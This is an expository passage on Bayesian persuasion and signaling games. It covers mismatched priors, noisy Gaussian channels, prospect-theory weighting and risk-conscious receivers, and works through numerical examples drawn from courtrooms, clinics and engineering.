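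Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can believe that nature was equally likely to have given them each other's priors, whatever the size of the universe, because pre-rationality would then require their priors to be the same. Yet most accounts of where people's leanings come from have this symmetry. If a gene makes you more optimistic than your sister, you did not inherit it because optimism was warranted. Hanson concludes that rationally different priors can hardly explain most human disagreement. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson suggest that typical disagreements come from random influences on belief and from priors that lead each person to believe they reason better than others do.

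The dispute depends on whether one accepts pre-rationality. Anyone who does has to explain why the process that formed their prior was more reliable than the one that formed somebody else's. Those who reject it can reply that reasoning begins with a prior, and that there is no earlier self to be consistent with. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an online essay about Hanson's paper, calls the argument "not clearly right" but grants that, if right, it strongly supports the common prior.

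The prior-ratio formula requires only that the receiver keeps a different prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. If Hanson is right, most such receivers are making a mistake, and the sender is exploiting an error instead of an honest difference of opinion, but the conviction rates are the same. The results would change if the sender had private information, because the choice of scheme would then be a clue to that information, and an alert receiver would respond to it. Alonso and Câmara point out that if the receiver overlooked the clue, the sender would be in the same position as one facing an open disagreement.

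### Receivers who have ruled out the truth

The formula also requires the receiver to have given every state a nonzero prior probability. If the receiver's prior for a state is zero, so is the ratio k, and no evidence will raise the posterior above zero. If a message can occur only in states that the receiver has ruled out, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so Bayes' rule leaves the posterior undefined.

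*Hide or Surprise* (Galperti, 2015) studies receivers of this kind with another court case. A lawyer is suing for damages, and the judge will award the amount that seems most likely to be correct. The true damage is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the lawyer gives these amounts probabilities of 0.35, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10. The judge is sure that it is either 0 or 2, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. They agree on the relative odds of 0 and 2 and differ only in that the judge has ruled out 1 and 3. Without an investigation, the judge awards nothing.

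The lawyer can hide an amount that the judge has ruled out. Suppose an investigation always produces a certain message when the damage is 1 and very rarely produces it when the damage is 2. A lawyer who sees this message is almost certain that the damage is 1, but the judge, who has ruled out 1, concludes that it is 2. The lawyer can also surprise the judge with evidence that fits neither 0 nor 2, the only amounts the judge considers possible. The judge must then replace the old prior, and Galperti assumes in this example that the judge adopts the lawyer's prior and updates it on the evidence.

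If the damage is 0 or 2, the lawyer can do no better than the original prosecutor's trick of grouping each case of 2 with an equal share of the cases of 0. This wins an award of 2 with an overall probability of 0.3, which adds 0.6 to the expected award. The other two amounts, 1 and 3, have a combined probability of 0.5, and Galperti compares three ways of handling them.

- Hiding both of them behind 2 earns 0.5 × 2 = 1, for a total of 1.6.
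- Never hiding anything means grouping the cases of 3 with an equal share of the cases of 1, which wins an award of 3 with probability 0.2, and accepting an award of 1 for the rest, which have probability 0.3. This earns 0.9, for a total of 1.5.
- Using the same grouping for the surprise, but hiding the remaining cases of 1 behind 2, earns 0.6 + 0.6, for a total of 1.8.

The lawyer can approach a total of 1.8 but never reach it, because the lawyer must sometimes send the message that hides a damage of 1 when the damage is 2, and does better the more rarely this happens. In general, a sender should surprise the receiver if, at some belief the sender could reach, the receiver's reaction to the surprise gives the sender more than hiding would. That condition holds here because proving a damage of 3 wins 3, while hiding it wins only 2.

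A receiver who rules out some states is thus useful to a sender when a state the receiver considers possible can stand in for the true one and gives the sender a higher payoff. Ruling out states can also hurt the sender. Galperti gives a case in which the sender would do better if the receiver had shared the sender's wider view from the start, and no scheme can bring that about. His figures also depend on which prior the receiver adopts after a surprise. A judge who adopted a different prior would make different awards, and Bayes' rule does not determine which one to adopt. In the published version, *Persuasion* (2019), Galperti starts from evidence that people are often reluctant to change their worldview, and works out when a persuader benefits from making them change it and when from concealing the disconfirming evidence.

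## Mismatched priors over a noisy channel

The schemes described so far deliver every message intact. Engineers usually cannot count on this, because radio links and cheap sensors add noise. The less reliable the message, the more the receiver relies on its prior. The effect of a prior mismatch on the sender therefore depends on the quality of the channel as well as on the two priors.

### The engineers' model

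The state is a number m, such as a temperature. The sender, or encoder, observes m and transmits a signal x. The channel adds normally distributed noise w, with mean zero and variance N. The receiver, or decoder, observes y = x + w and makes an estimate u of the state. The receiver's loss is the squared error, (m − u)², so the mean of its posterior minimizes its expected loss.

A sender with unlimited power could make the noise negligible, so the model limits the average of x² to P. Some versions instead subtract a penalty proportional to the power used from the sender's payoff.

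If the players share a normal prior with variance σ² and both want an accurate estimate, the best scheme is linear. The sender subtracts the prior mean from m and scales the result to use all the power. The expected squared error is σ²N / (P + N). With σ², P and N all equal to 1, this is 0.5, compared with 1 if the sender stays silent.

### From Başar to "Bayesian manipulation"

Tamer Başar introduced different priors into problems of this kind in *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models* (1985). Each player has a quadratic loss, private measurements of an unknown quantity, and their own probability model. Even if their losses are identical, the players disagree about the expected loss of any plan, so a team problem becomes a game. Başar found that, with normal priors, the players use linear strategies in a Nash equilibrium, but generally non-linear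 ones when one player commits first.

Akyol, Nadendla, Langbort and Başar added a conflict of interest in *Bayesian Manipulation with Mismatched Priors*, a presentation at a San Diego workshop in February 2017. Only later papers describe its findings. The same four researchers summarise it in *Strategic Communication Between Prospect Theoretic Agents over a Gaussian Test Channel* (2017), a paper about people who weigh probabilities unevenly. They report that the committed sender's best scheme was still linear, and that the sender could use the mismatch to send false information and gain at the receiver's expense. *Strategic Communication with Side Information at the Decoder* (2019) also mentions an extension of Akyol, Langbort and Başar's earlier results to players who disagree about both the source and the channel.

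A simple case without noise shows how a mismatch can have this effect. Suppose the sender wants the receiver's estimate of m to equal m + θ, where θ is a bias that only the sender observes. The variables m and θ are independent, each with variance 1, and m has mean 0. The sender commits to transmitting m + θ, and the receiver tries to remove the bias.

If both players know that θ averages 1, the receiver subtracts 1 from the message and halves the rest. The sender's expected squared error, measured from m + θ, is 1.5, and the receiver's, measured from m, is 0.5. Now suppose the receiver wrongly believes that θ averages 0. It subtracts nothing and just halves the message, so its estimates are too high by 0.5 on average. The sender's loss falls to 0.75 and the receiver's rises to 0.75. The receiver still discounts the message for exaggeration, but by too little. (The sum is not quite the sender's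 best scheme. With the best linear mix of m and θ, the mismatch cuts the sender's loss from 1.38 to 0.67.)

The sender's loss depends on the direction of the receiver's error. A receiver who believes that θ averages 2 discounts too much, and the sender's loss under the same scheme rises to 2.75. The receiver's loss is again 0.75, so this mistake hurts both players.

### When both sides want an accurate estimate

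In *Quadratic Signaling with Prior Mismatch at an Encoder and Decoder*, Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) removed the conflict of interest, so both players want a small squared error and only their priors differ. They suggest that in some applications the sender's prior can reasonably be treated as correct, because the sender may be able to correct it by observing many samples of the source before transmitting, while the receiver sees only what the sender reveals.

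A mismatch can never help the sender in this setting. Under any scheme, the sender expects the smallest error when the receiver's estimate is the mean of the sender's own posterior. A receiver with a different prior will generally choose a different estimate, which the sender expects to be worse.

Suppose the sender's prior for m has mean 0, the receiver's has mean 1, and both have variance 1, with P and N also equal to 1. The best linear scheme is to send x = m. The receiver gives equal weight to the message and its prior mean, so its estimate is u = (y + 1)/2. The sender expects this estimate to be 0.5 too high, with a squared error of 0.75 instead of the 0.5 it would expect if the priors matched. The receiver still expects a squared error of 0.5.

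The sender cannot correct the estimate by subtracting a constant from every signal, because the receiver knows the scheme and would add the constant back. A sender who can commit to a scheme therefore uses no power on such a shift. Without commitment, the sender takes the receiver's rule as given and uses power to lower the signal, trying to pull the estimate down. In the linear Nash equilibrium the signal is 0.71 × (m − 1), and under the sender's prior half the power goes to the shift. The receiver expects the shift and undoes it, so the only effect is a weaker signal.

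| Gap between prior means | Sender's expected loss if silent | With commitment, best linear scheme | Without commitment, linear equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.50 | 3.61 |

The variances matter too. Let σₛ² be the variance of the sender's prior, σᵣ² that of the receiver's, and δ the gap between their means. If the sender multiplies m by A, the sender's expected loss is

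[A²σᵣ⁴N + N²(σₛ² + δ²)] / (A²σᵣ² + N)².

A receiver that is wrong about the mean does the sender less damage if it is also less confident. With a gap of 1 and the other values as before, the sender's loss is 1.32 when the receiver's variance is only 0.25, because the receiver is confident in a wrong prior and gives the signal little weight. Raising the variance to 2 cuts the loss to 0.67, below the 0.75 from a receiver with the right variance. Any further increase makes the receiver trust the noisy signal too much, and at a variance of 4 the loss is 0.72. For a fixed A, the best variance is always σₛ² + δ², the sender's expected squared distance between m and the receiver's prior mean.

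### Schemes that are not linear

Linear schemes are no longer always best when the priors differ. Kazıklı and colleagues prove this with examples. In one, both priors have mean 0, but the sender's variance is 1 and the receiver's is 3. The power limit is 0.1 and the noise variance is 0.4, so the channel is poor. The receiver expects large values of m, so it mistakes a lot of noise for signal. A linear scheme at full power gives the sender an expected loss of 1.06, which is worse than the loss of 1 from silence.

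The sender can reduce the loss to about 0.94 by transmitting only the sign of m, with one fixed signal for all positive numbers and its opposite for all negative ones. The receiver knows that only two signals are possible, so its estimate stays between −1.38 and 1.38, however large the noise. In the terms of the 2026 paper by Kazıklı and colleagues on truth and misinformation, this is truthful hiding of information, here by a sender who wants the receiver to be accurate.

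In the other example, where the total cost includes the sender's power, the sign scheme lowers that cost from 6.12 to 5.90. Both gains are modest, and in simulations the sign scheme beat the best linear one only when the priors were very different. Still, the examples agree with Başar's result from 1985. They are hard to reconcile with the linear optimum reported for the 2017 presentation, unless that work considered only linear schemes, as Nadendla and colleagues do in their paper.

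A sender may still have reason to use a linear scheme. If sender and receiver shared a normal prior, the best scheme would be linear, so a receiver who sees the sender announce a non-linear one can infer that their priors differ, or may suspect that their aims differ. Kazıklı and colleagues suggest that the sender might accept a larger error to protect its credibility.

### Removing the noise

If the channel has no noise and signals are free, the game becomes cheap talk, and the mismatch stops mattering. Kazıklı and colleagues prove that the players then have a fully informative equilibrium, with or without commitment, as long as they agree on which sets of values have zero probability. The sender transmits m, the receiver believes it, and the error is zero under either prior, so neither player has a reason to do anything else. (Without commitment there is also an equilibrium in which the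 sender babbles and the receiver ignores it, as in every cheap-talk game.)

A better channel moves the players towards this outcome. In the worked case with a gap of 1, raising the power limit from 1 to 9 reduces the receiver's weight on its own prior from a half to a tenth, so the mismatch adds 0.01 to the sender's loss instead of 0.25.

A clear channel does not cure a difference in goals. Munif, Varma and Lasaulce (2026), in *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch*, study players who share a prior but want different responses to the state. The receiver wants its estimate to equal m, while the sender wants it to equal am − b. Without noise, a committed sender reveals everything if a is above 1/2 and nothing if a is below it. The proof rewrites the sender's expected loss as

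(1 − 2a) E[u²] + a constant.

More information makes the receiver's estimates vary more, which raises E[u²]. A higher E[u²] lowers the sender's loss if a is above 1/2 and raises it if a is below 1/2.

When the sender and receiver share a prior, the fixed offset b does not affect the choice of scheme, because the sender cannot expect to shift the receiver's average estimate. The offset would matter if their priors differed.

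A sender with several quantities to report can treat each differently. In a two-dimensional example from Munif and colleagues, a is 0.8 for one quantity and 0.2 for the other. If the two are independent, the sender fully reveals the quantity with a = 0.8 and hides the other. If they are correlated, the receiver can infer something about the hidden quantity from the signal, so the sender adjusts the mixture it reveals.

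The 2026 paper by Kazıklı and colleagues proves that when one player's gain is the other's loss, a committed sender with the same prior as the receiver should reveal nothing. But Alonso and Câmara's theorem shows that with at least three states, even a directly opposed sender can gain from some scheme under almost any pair of different priors.

When the channel is noisy and the sender is penalized for using power, a mismatch in either goals or priors can stop the sender from transmitting. For a shared prior with variance σ² and channel noise with variance N, Munif and colleagues find that the sender transmits only if the penalty per unit of power is below (2a − 1)σ²/N. This limit is σ²/N when the players' goals agree (a = 1), and it falls to zero as a approaches 1/2. Kazıklı and colleagues give an example of mismatched priors in which the sender's variance is 1, the receiver's is 4, the means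 are equal and N is 0.25. A sender limited to linear schemes transmits when the penalty is 1 but not when it is 2. If both players held the sender's prior, the sender would transmit at any penalty below 4, and if both held the receiver's, at any penalty below 16.

### Small mismatches

No two real devices or people have exactly the same prior, so engineers want to know whether a slight mismatch does only slight damage. Kazıklı and colleagues prove that it does for normal priors, in the sense that the committed sender's expected loss changes continuously as the priors move apart.

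In the worked case, the sender's loss from the best possible scheme, linear or not, is at least 0.5, because a mismatch never helps this sender. It is at most 0.5 + δ²/4, because the sender can always use the linear scheme. The two bounds meet as the gap δ shrinks to zero.

The guarantee is weaker for other priors. If the sender's prior approaches the receiver's, and the receiver's has finite variance, the sender's loss cannot jump above its common-prior level. If the receiver's prior approaches the sender's, the theorem rules out only a sudden drop below that level, so a small error in the receiver's prior could, in principle, cause a large loss.

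In *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game*, Sarıtas, Gezici and Yüksel (2019) appear to reach the opposite conclusion for a state with two possible values. Their sender assigns a signal level to each state, within power limits. The receiver sees the level plus noise and must pick a state. The key quantity is the separation d, the distance between the two levels divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

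In the court example, the prosecutor is now a forensic analyst who, like the judge, wants correct verdicts and minds both kinds of error equally. The analyst's prior of guilt is 0.3. If the judge shares it, the analyst should use the largest possible separation, however poor the channel. The same is true if the judge's prior is 0.2. In the analyst's view, that judge is too ready to acquit, and convicts only on very strong evidence.

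A judge whose prior is 0.4 would acquit without a message, which the analyst believes is right 70 percent of the time. With a message, the judge will convict on evidence that the analyst considers too weak. If the largest possible separation is 0.5, the analyst expects 31.5 percent of verdicts to be wrong with a message and 30 percent without one, so silence is better. The analyst should transmit only if the channel allows a separation of more than about 0.7.

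In general, when the players have the same losses and differ only in their priors, the committed sender uses either full separation or none. If both kinds of error are equally bad, silence can be best only when the receiver's default choice is right more often than the receiver thinks.

Sarıtas and colleagues call the committed equilibrium "not robust" because a slight mismatch can turn it from informative to uninformative, but on any given channel, a small enough mismatch leaves the scheme unchanged. With a separation of 0.5, the judge's prior can rise from 0.3 to about 0.35 before the analyst falls silent, while with a separation of 0.25 it can rise only to about 0.315. Any mismatch in this direction makes silence better if the channel is poor enough.

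The Nash equilibrium does not have this weakness. Without commitment, the sender takes the receiver's cut-off as given and reduces both kinds of error by moving each signal level as far from it as possible. This choice does not depend on the sender's prior, so Sarıtas and colleagues find an informative equilibrium at full power whatever the two priors are, as well as an uninformative one. This robustness does not benefit the sender. With the judge at 0.4 and a separation of 0.5, the analyst expects 31.5 percent wrong verdicts in the informative Nash equilibrium, but could lower that to 30 percent by committing to silence.

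The two results on small mismatches are compatible because the continuity theorem concerns the sender's expected loss, while Sarıtas and colleagues describe the scheme. With a separation of 0.5, the analyst switches to silence when the judge's prior reaches about 0.353. At that point the analyst expects 30 percent wrong verdicts with or without messages, so the analyst's loss does not jump when the scheme changes. But the judge's expected error rate, calculated from the judge's own prior, rises from 34.0 to 35.3 percent when the messages stop.

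The best linear scheme can jump in the normal case too. In the example with variances of 1 and 4, it changes from multiplying m by 0.56 to sending nothing as the penalty on power passes 4/3. Such a jump needs a large mismatch. With a fixed power limit instead of a penalty, sending nothing can be better for the sender than every informative linear scheme only if the receiver's variance is more than twice σₛ² + δ². Below that level, the sender transmits however poor the channel is.

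The judge's case has no such safety margin because a verdict cannot change by a small amount. A receiver estimating a number adjusts the estimate slightly after a weak signal, whereas a judge ignores nearly all weak signals and convicts only in the rare cases where the noisy observation is extreme enough to raise the probability of guilt to at least 0.5. Over a very poor channel, most of those observations raise it only just past 0.5. The analyst starts from a lower prior, which puts the same defendants' probability of guilt slightly below 0.5, and so expects most of the extra convictions to be mistakes.

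## Receivers who weigh probabilities unevenly

A receiver can have the right prior, update it correctly and still not choose by expected payoff. Many people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, describes this tendency with a weighting function W, which converts each outcome's probability into a decision weight. A value function v rates the outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. An option with outcomes xᵢ and probabilities pᵢ is then worth Σ W(pᵢ) v(xᵢ).

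These weights need not add up to one. In 1978 Uday Karmarkar divided the sum by Σ W(pᵢ) so that they do. With two possible outcomes and W(p) = p^α, where α is between 0 and 1, Karmarkar's version raises the odds to the power α. If α = 0.6, a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.06, and 0.1 gets 0.21. A probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, while 0.9 falls to 0.79. The weights affect only the choice, so the person may still know the true probabilities.

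### Weighting a continuous quantity

The engineers' receiver estimates a number that can take any value, so each exact value has probability zero and there is nothing for W to act on. Rieger and Wang (2008), in *Prospect theory for continuous distributions*, solved this by cutting the distribution into a histogram, treating each bar as one outcome, and making the bars ever thinner. If W(p) behaves like a multiple of p^α near zero, Karmarkar's formula approaches

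∫ v(x) p(x)^α dx / ∫ p(x)^α dx,

where p(x) is now the probability density. In other words, the person raises the density to the power α, rescales it so that it again totals one, and takes an ordinary average.

With W(p) = p^0.6, the weights before rescaling add up to 6.3 for 100 equally likely bars and 39.8 for 10,000. Without Karmarkar's division, anyone could make a gamble with a positive value look as attractive as they liked by describing its outcomes in finer detail.

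As the bars get thinner, all their probabilities approach zero, so the shape of W away from zero stops mattering. Rieger and Wang acknowledge that this is a drawback, because it leaves α as the only parameter to fit to a person's behaviour. A rival approach, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), applies the weighting function to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of losing at least a given amount. According to Rieger and Wang, experiments have not settled which version describes people better.

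### Why the bias cancels out for normal distributions

Nadendla and colleagues gave decision weights to both players on the engineers' noisy channel. Both players want a small squared error, but the sender weighs probabilities with exponent αₛ and the receiver with αᵣ. The rest of the model is as before, with a prior mean of 0 and a sender who commits to a linear scheme x = Am.

By Bayes' rule, the receiver's posterior after observing y is normal, with

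mean c = Aσ²y / (A²σ² + N) and variance s² = σ²N / (A²σ² + N).

A normal density with mean c and variance s² is proportional to exp(−(m − c)² / 2s²). Raising this to the power α gives exp(−α(m − c)² / 2s²), which is a normal density with the same mean but variance s²/α. The weighting makes extreme values count for more, but equally on both sides of the mean, so the receiver's best estimate is still c.

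Strictly, Nadendla and colleagues weight the joint density of the state and the received signal, but the algebra is the same. A biased player acts as if the variances of the state and the noise were both multiplied by 1/α. Their ratio, which determines how much the receiver trusts the signal, is unchanged.

The sender expects the receiver to choose c, and so perceives a loss of

(1/αₛ) × σ²N / (A²σ² + N).

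The bias only multiplies the loss by a constant. The loss still falls as A rises, so the sender still uses all the available power, and A²σ² = P. The perceived loss is then (1/αₛ) × σ²N / (P + N) for the sender, and the same expression with αᵣ for the receiver. The sender can't exploit the receiver's uneven weighting, though a sender with a private bias can exploit a mismatched prior on the same kind of channel.

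With σ², P and N all equal to 1, the average squared error is 0.5 whatever the exponents. A player with an exponent of 0.5 perceives it as 1, and one with an exponent of 0.25 perceives it as 2. The player with an exponent of 0.5 would need a power limit of 3 instead of 1 to reduce the perceived loss to 0.5. By Nadendla and colleagues' theorem, the bias makes the players less satisfied, because dividing by an exponent below 1 increases the perceived loss, although they write in their introduction that it makes the players "more satisfied".

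### How far the neutrality reaches

Nadendla and colleagues assumed squared errors, linear schemes, normal distributions and a shared goal. Some of these assumptions matter much more than others.

The weighted density is symmetric around c, so the receiver chooses c under squared error or any other loss that depends only on the size of the error and grows with it. The receiver also chooses c under cumulative weights, where the perceived loss depends on the probability that the error exceeds each possible size. For a normal posterior, choosing c minimizes all these probabilities, so no increasing weighting function can favour a different estimate.

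The bias is no longer neutral when the loss is lopsided. Suppose the receiver is choosing the height of a flood wall, and each centimetre too low causes nine times as much loss as each centimetre too high. An unbiased receiver builds to the 90th percentile of the posterior, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. A receiver with the Rieger–Wang weights and an exponent of 0.6 perceives a wider distribution and builds to 1.65 standard deviations above the mean. This benefits a sender who gains from a higher wall, such as a concrete supplier.

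A difference in goals alone does not change the result. *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (2016) studies a game with a committed sender in which the state m and the sender's private bias θ are jointly normal. In the earlier case without noise, the sender wants the estimate to equal m + θ. If we change that case so that θ averages 0 and both players know this, the best linear scheme for a sender who weighs probabilities evenly is to transmit m + 0.62θ, for a loss of 0.38. If the sender instead weighs probabilities with an exponent of 0.6, the perceived loss from every linear scheme is multiplied by 1/0.6, so m + 0.62θ is still the best of them.

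The restriction to linear schemes matters more. Let σ², P and N all equal 1 and let both exponents be 0.5. The best linear scheme then has a perceived loss of 1. The scheme x = 0.67m + 0.1m³ uses about the same power but lowers the perceived loss to 0.87 or less, because it puts more of that power into extreme values of m, which the sender overweights. Its true average error is higher than the linear scheme's 0.5, so the sender's own bias has led to a worse choice. Nadendla and colleagues left non-linear schemes for future work.

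The sender's bias also matters when the sender faces a penalty for each unit of power instead of a fixed limit. With σ² = N = 1 and a penalty of 0.25 per unit, an unbiased sender uses a power of 1, while a sender with an exponent of 0.5 uses 1.83 because errors seem twice as bad to it. The extra power reduces the true average error from 0.5 to 0.35, which benefits the receiver, but the sender incurs a larger power penalty.

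Finally, the neutrality holds only if the receiver distorts the noise as well as the prior. Kazıklı and colleagues describe prospect theory's weights as a subjective view of the prior probabilities. If a receiver with an exponent of 0.5 applied the weights only to the prior, the result would be an ordinary prior mismatch. The receiver would treat the state as having a variance of 2 and the noise as having a variance of 1, so it would trust the signal too much, and the average squared error in the basic case would rise from 0.5 to 0.56.

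Nadendla and colleagues also planned to combine uneven weighting with mismatched priors. A later paper, *Framing Effects on Strategic Information Design under Receiver Distrust and Unknown State* (Brown and Nadendla, 2020), instead combined mismatched priors with distrust. In it, the receiver averages its own belief with the one the sender reports. The sender has no reason to misreport if the receiver trusts it completely or not at all. With partial trust, the sender may exaggerate to offset the receiver's own belief.

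### Skewed distributions

The result for normal distributions depends on symmetry. In *Effects of Subjective Biases on Strategic Information Transmission*, Nadendla et al. (2018) studied a receiver who tries to recover a "desired version" of the source. They found that the players' strategies again do not depend on either player's bias when the distributions are normal, but depend on both biases when the distributions are exponential.

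An exponential density with mean 1 is e^(−m) for positive m, and its only tail is a long one on the right. Raising it to the power 0.6 gives e^(−0.6m), which after rescaling is an exponential density with mean 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The weighting raises the mean because it thickens the right tail.

A sender who wants the receiver's estimate to be high can gain from the receiver's bias by withholding information. An unbiased receiver's estimate averages 1 whether the sender reveals everything or nothing. A receiver with an exponent of 0.6 estimates 1.67 if the sender reveals nothing, but if the sender reveals m, the receiver is always right and the estimate averages 1.

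On a noisy channel, the bias can raise or lower the receiver's estimate. Suppose the sender transmits m itself, the noise is also exponential, and the receiver observes y = 2, so the state must lie between 0 and 2. If the noise has mean 0.5, which is smaller than the state's mean, an unbiased receiver estimates 1.31 and a receiver with an exponent of 0.6 estimates 1.20. If the noise has mean 2, the estimates are 0.84 and 0.90. The posterior is a piece of an exponential curve, rising in the first case and falling in the second. The weighting flattens this curve, which moves the estimate towards the midpoint of 1. The sender therefore needs to know how noisy the channel is to tell whether the bias helps.

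### Yes-or-no choices

In the court example, the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, because both kinds of error are equally bad. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, an unbiased judge convicts only if the probability is at least 0.9. In general, a threshold of t means that a wrongful conviction is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

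Now let the judge update correctly but weigh the two possibilities with Karmarkar's formula. The judge convicts if the odds of guilt, raised to the power α, are at least t / (1 − t). The true odds of guilt must therefore be at least

[t / (1 − t)]^(1/α).

With equal costs, the right-hand side is 1 for any α, so a threshold of 0.5 does not move. Thresholds above 0.5 rise and those below it fall. The table assumes an exponent of 0.6 for illustration, not as an estimate for real judges.

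| Threshold without weighting | Belief needed with exponent 0.6 | Prior | Sender's best success rate, unbiased receiver | Sender's best success rate, biased receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 0.138 | 0.10 | 40% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.862 | 0.30 | 40% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.30 | 33.3% | 30.8% |

The prosecutor loses a few convictions when the judge is supposed to be nearly certain of guilt before convicting. The first row could describe a clinic that earns a fee for each treatment, and patients who accept treatment if they think their chance of having a rare disease is at least 10 percent. One person in a hundred has the disease. If the patients are unbiased, the clinic can design a test that leads 10 percent of them to accept. If they are biased, it can get about 40 percent to accept, though only one in 40 of those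 treated is ill.

The sender can gain much more from the bias than it can lose. With an exponent of 0.6, the bias never lowers the sender's success rate by more than about 13 percent, and the largest loss occurs at a threshold near 0.73. The gain has no such limit, because as the threshold approaches zero, the belief needed falls much faster than the threshold does. If the prior lies between the belief needed and the threshold, the receiver acts without any persuasion. Patients with a prior of 0.05, for example, would all accept treatment without a test.

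These thresholds do not depend on Karmarkar's version of the theory. Rieger and Wang give Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function as p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ). Its denominator is the same for p and 1 − p, so it cancels when the judge compares the two errors. Cumulative weights also give the same thresholds, because each verdict has only one possible bad outcome. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) shows that concavification still works for a receiver who updates correctly and distorts probabilities only when choosing.

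The value function can move the threshold too. Suppose a buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 on a bad one, compared with not buying, and the prior probability of a good product is 0.3. An unbiased buyer needs a probability of 0.5, so the seller can sell 60 percent of the time. Rieger and Wang cite an estimate that losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains, which raises the threshold to 0.69 and cuts sales to 43 percent. Adding an exponent of 0.6 raises the threshold to 0.79 and cuts sales to 38 percent. *Probabilistic risk sensitivity and loss aversion in cumulative prospect theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) uses such thresholds to measure a person's attitude to risk.

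A high threshold in real data can have causes other than decision weights. Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, paid 400 online workers to guess which of two urns a ball had come from. Because the bonus for a correct guess was the same for either urn, the threshold should have been 0.5, with or without Karmarkar weights. When the prior probability of the urn that the sender favoured was 0.4, the best scheme in the data brought workers to a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7. Tang and Ho explain this with a model in which workers' choices include random noise and their beliefs are pulled towards a reference value.

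Noise alone can have this effect. At a posterior of exactly 0.5, a noisy receiver does what the sender wants only half the time, so the sender can do better with stronger evidence, even though it can't send it as often. In one version of the model with moderate noise (β = 5 in Tang and Ho's notation) and a prior of 0.3, the best posterior to aim for is 0.68, which gives a success rate of 38 percent, compared with 30 percent when aiming for 0.5.

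### When messages must say more than what to do

With two states and two actions, the sender needs only two messages, and each amounts to a recommendation. With more states or actions, one message per action is always enough for an expected-payoff receiver. If two messages both lead to a conviction, the prosecutor can merge them, because the expected payoff from convicting after the merged message is an average of the payoffs after the original two.

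Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink (2022), in *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents*, study receivers for whom this argument fails. They call a receiver risk-conscious if the value of an action may depend non-linearly on beliefs. Their examples include receivers who follow cumulative prospect theory and customers who join a queue only if the average wait plus some multiple of its standard deviation is short enough. Ordinary risk aversion alone does not make a receiver depart from expected utility, because it changes how the receiver values money but not how they weigh probabilities.

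The court example can show how decision weights cause the problem. Suppose that if the defendant is innocent, the culprit is either the neighbour or the lodger, each with a prior probability of 0.35. The judge minds both errors equally but weighs each of the three possibilities separately, by raising its probability to the power of 0.6. Two probabilities of 0.25 then together carry more weight than one of 0.5. If the message leaves both alternatives open and equally likely, the judge convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.61, so the prosecutor can win at most 49 percent of cases.

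The prosecutor can get back to 60 percent by using two incriminating messages. One clears the lodger and leaves even odds between the defendant and the neighbour, and the other clears the neighbour. The judge convicts after either message, but would acquit after a single message that merged them.

Vagueness helps the sender when the uncertainty is among possibilities that favour the desired action. Suppose the culprit's identity is no longer in doubt in this way, but a guilty defendant may have either planned the crime or carried it out, each with a prior probability of 0.15. If the message leaves the role open, the judge convicts when the total probability of guilt is only 0.39, and the prosecutor can win 78 percent of cases. A prosecutor who always specified the role would win 60 percent. So a sender facing this kind of receiver should be specific about the possibilities that count against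 the desired action and vague about those that count in its favour. Both effects disappear if the judge first groups possibilities that have the same consequence, or uses cumulative weights.

An example from Anunrojwong and colleagues shows how much an extra message can help the sender. The example has four equally likely states, numbered 0 to 3. The receiver acts only if one of the states 0, 1 and 2 has a probability of at least 2/3, so without a message the receiver never acts. The sender sends a different message in each of states 0, 1 and 2, and picks one of those three messages at random in state 3. After any message, one of the first three states has a probability of 3/4, so the receiver always acts. With only two messages, the sender can get the receiver to act at most 3/8 of the time. No scheme could make an expected-utility receiver act every time if that receiver would refuse on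 the prior alone.

To find the best scheme in general, Anunrojwong and colleagues work with the joint probability of each state and action. For each state, these probabilities must add up to its prior probability. For each action, the receiver's average belief when taking it must be a weighted average of beliefs at which that action is best. The action need not be best at the average itself, so the method covers receivers who would switch actions if messages were merged. The sender's expected payoff is linear in the joint probabilities, so the sender maximizes a linear function over a convex set. The sender then splits each average belief into beliefs at which the receiver takes that action, using at most as many messages per action as there are states.

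The messages can be simpler still if the receiver has two actions, the sender always prefers the same one, and the receiver's utility is convex in beliefs. Each message then either reveals the state or leaves the receiver unsure between two states, as the prosecutor's two incriminating messages do.

### Receivers who look at the worst cases

Some receivers care mainly about how badly things could go. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (Chen, 2026) models a receiver who judges an action by its average payoff in the worst fraction r of cases, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. If the buyer who gains or loses 1, with no loss aversion or decision weights, looks only at the worst half of cases, they buy only when the probability of a good product is at least 0.75. The seller's success rate then falls from 60 to 40 percent. When the alternative is safe, this kind of caution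 can only make a risky purchase harder to sell, whereas decision weights can lower the threshold for buying.

Merging messages can fail here too. Suppose one message tells the buyer that the product will certainly break even, and another that it will lose 1 with probability 1/4 and gain 1 otherwise. The worst half of cases averages zero after either message, so the buyer is willing to buy. If the two messages are equally frequent and the seller merges them, the worst half consists of losses (1/8 of all cases) and break-evens (3/8). It no longer includes the gains that offset the losses, so its average falls to −0.25 and the buyer refuses.

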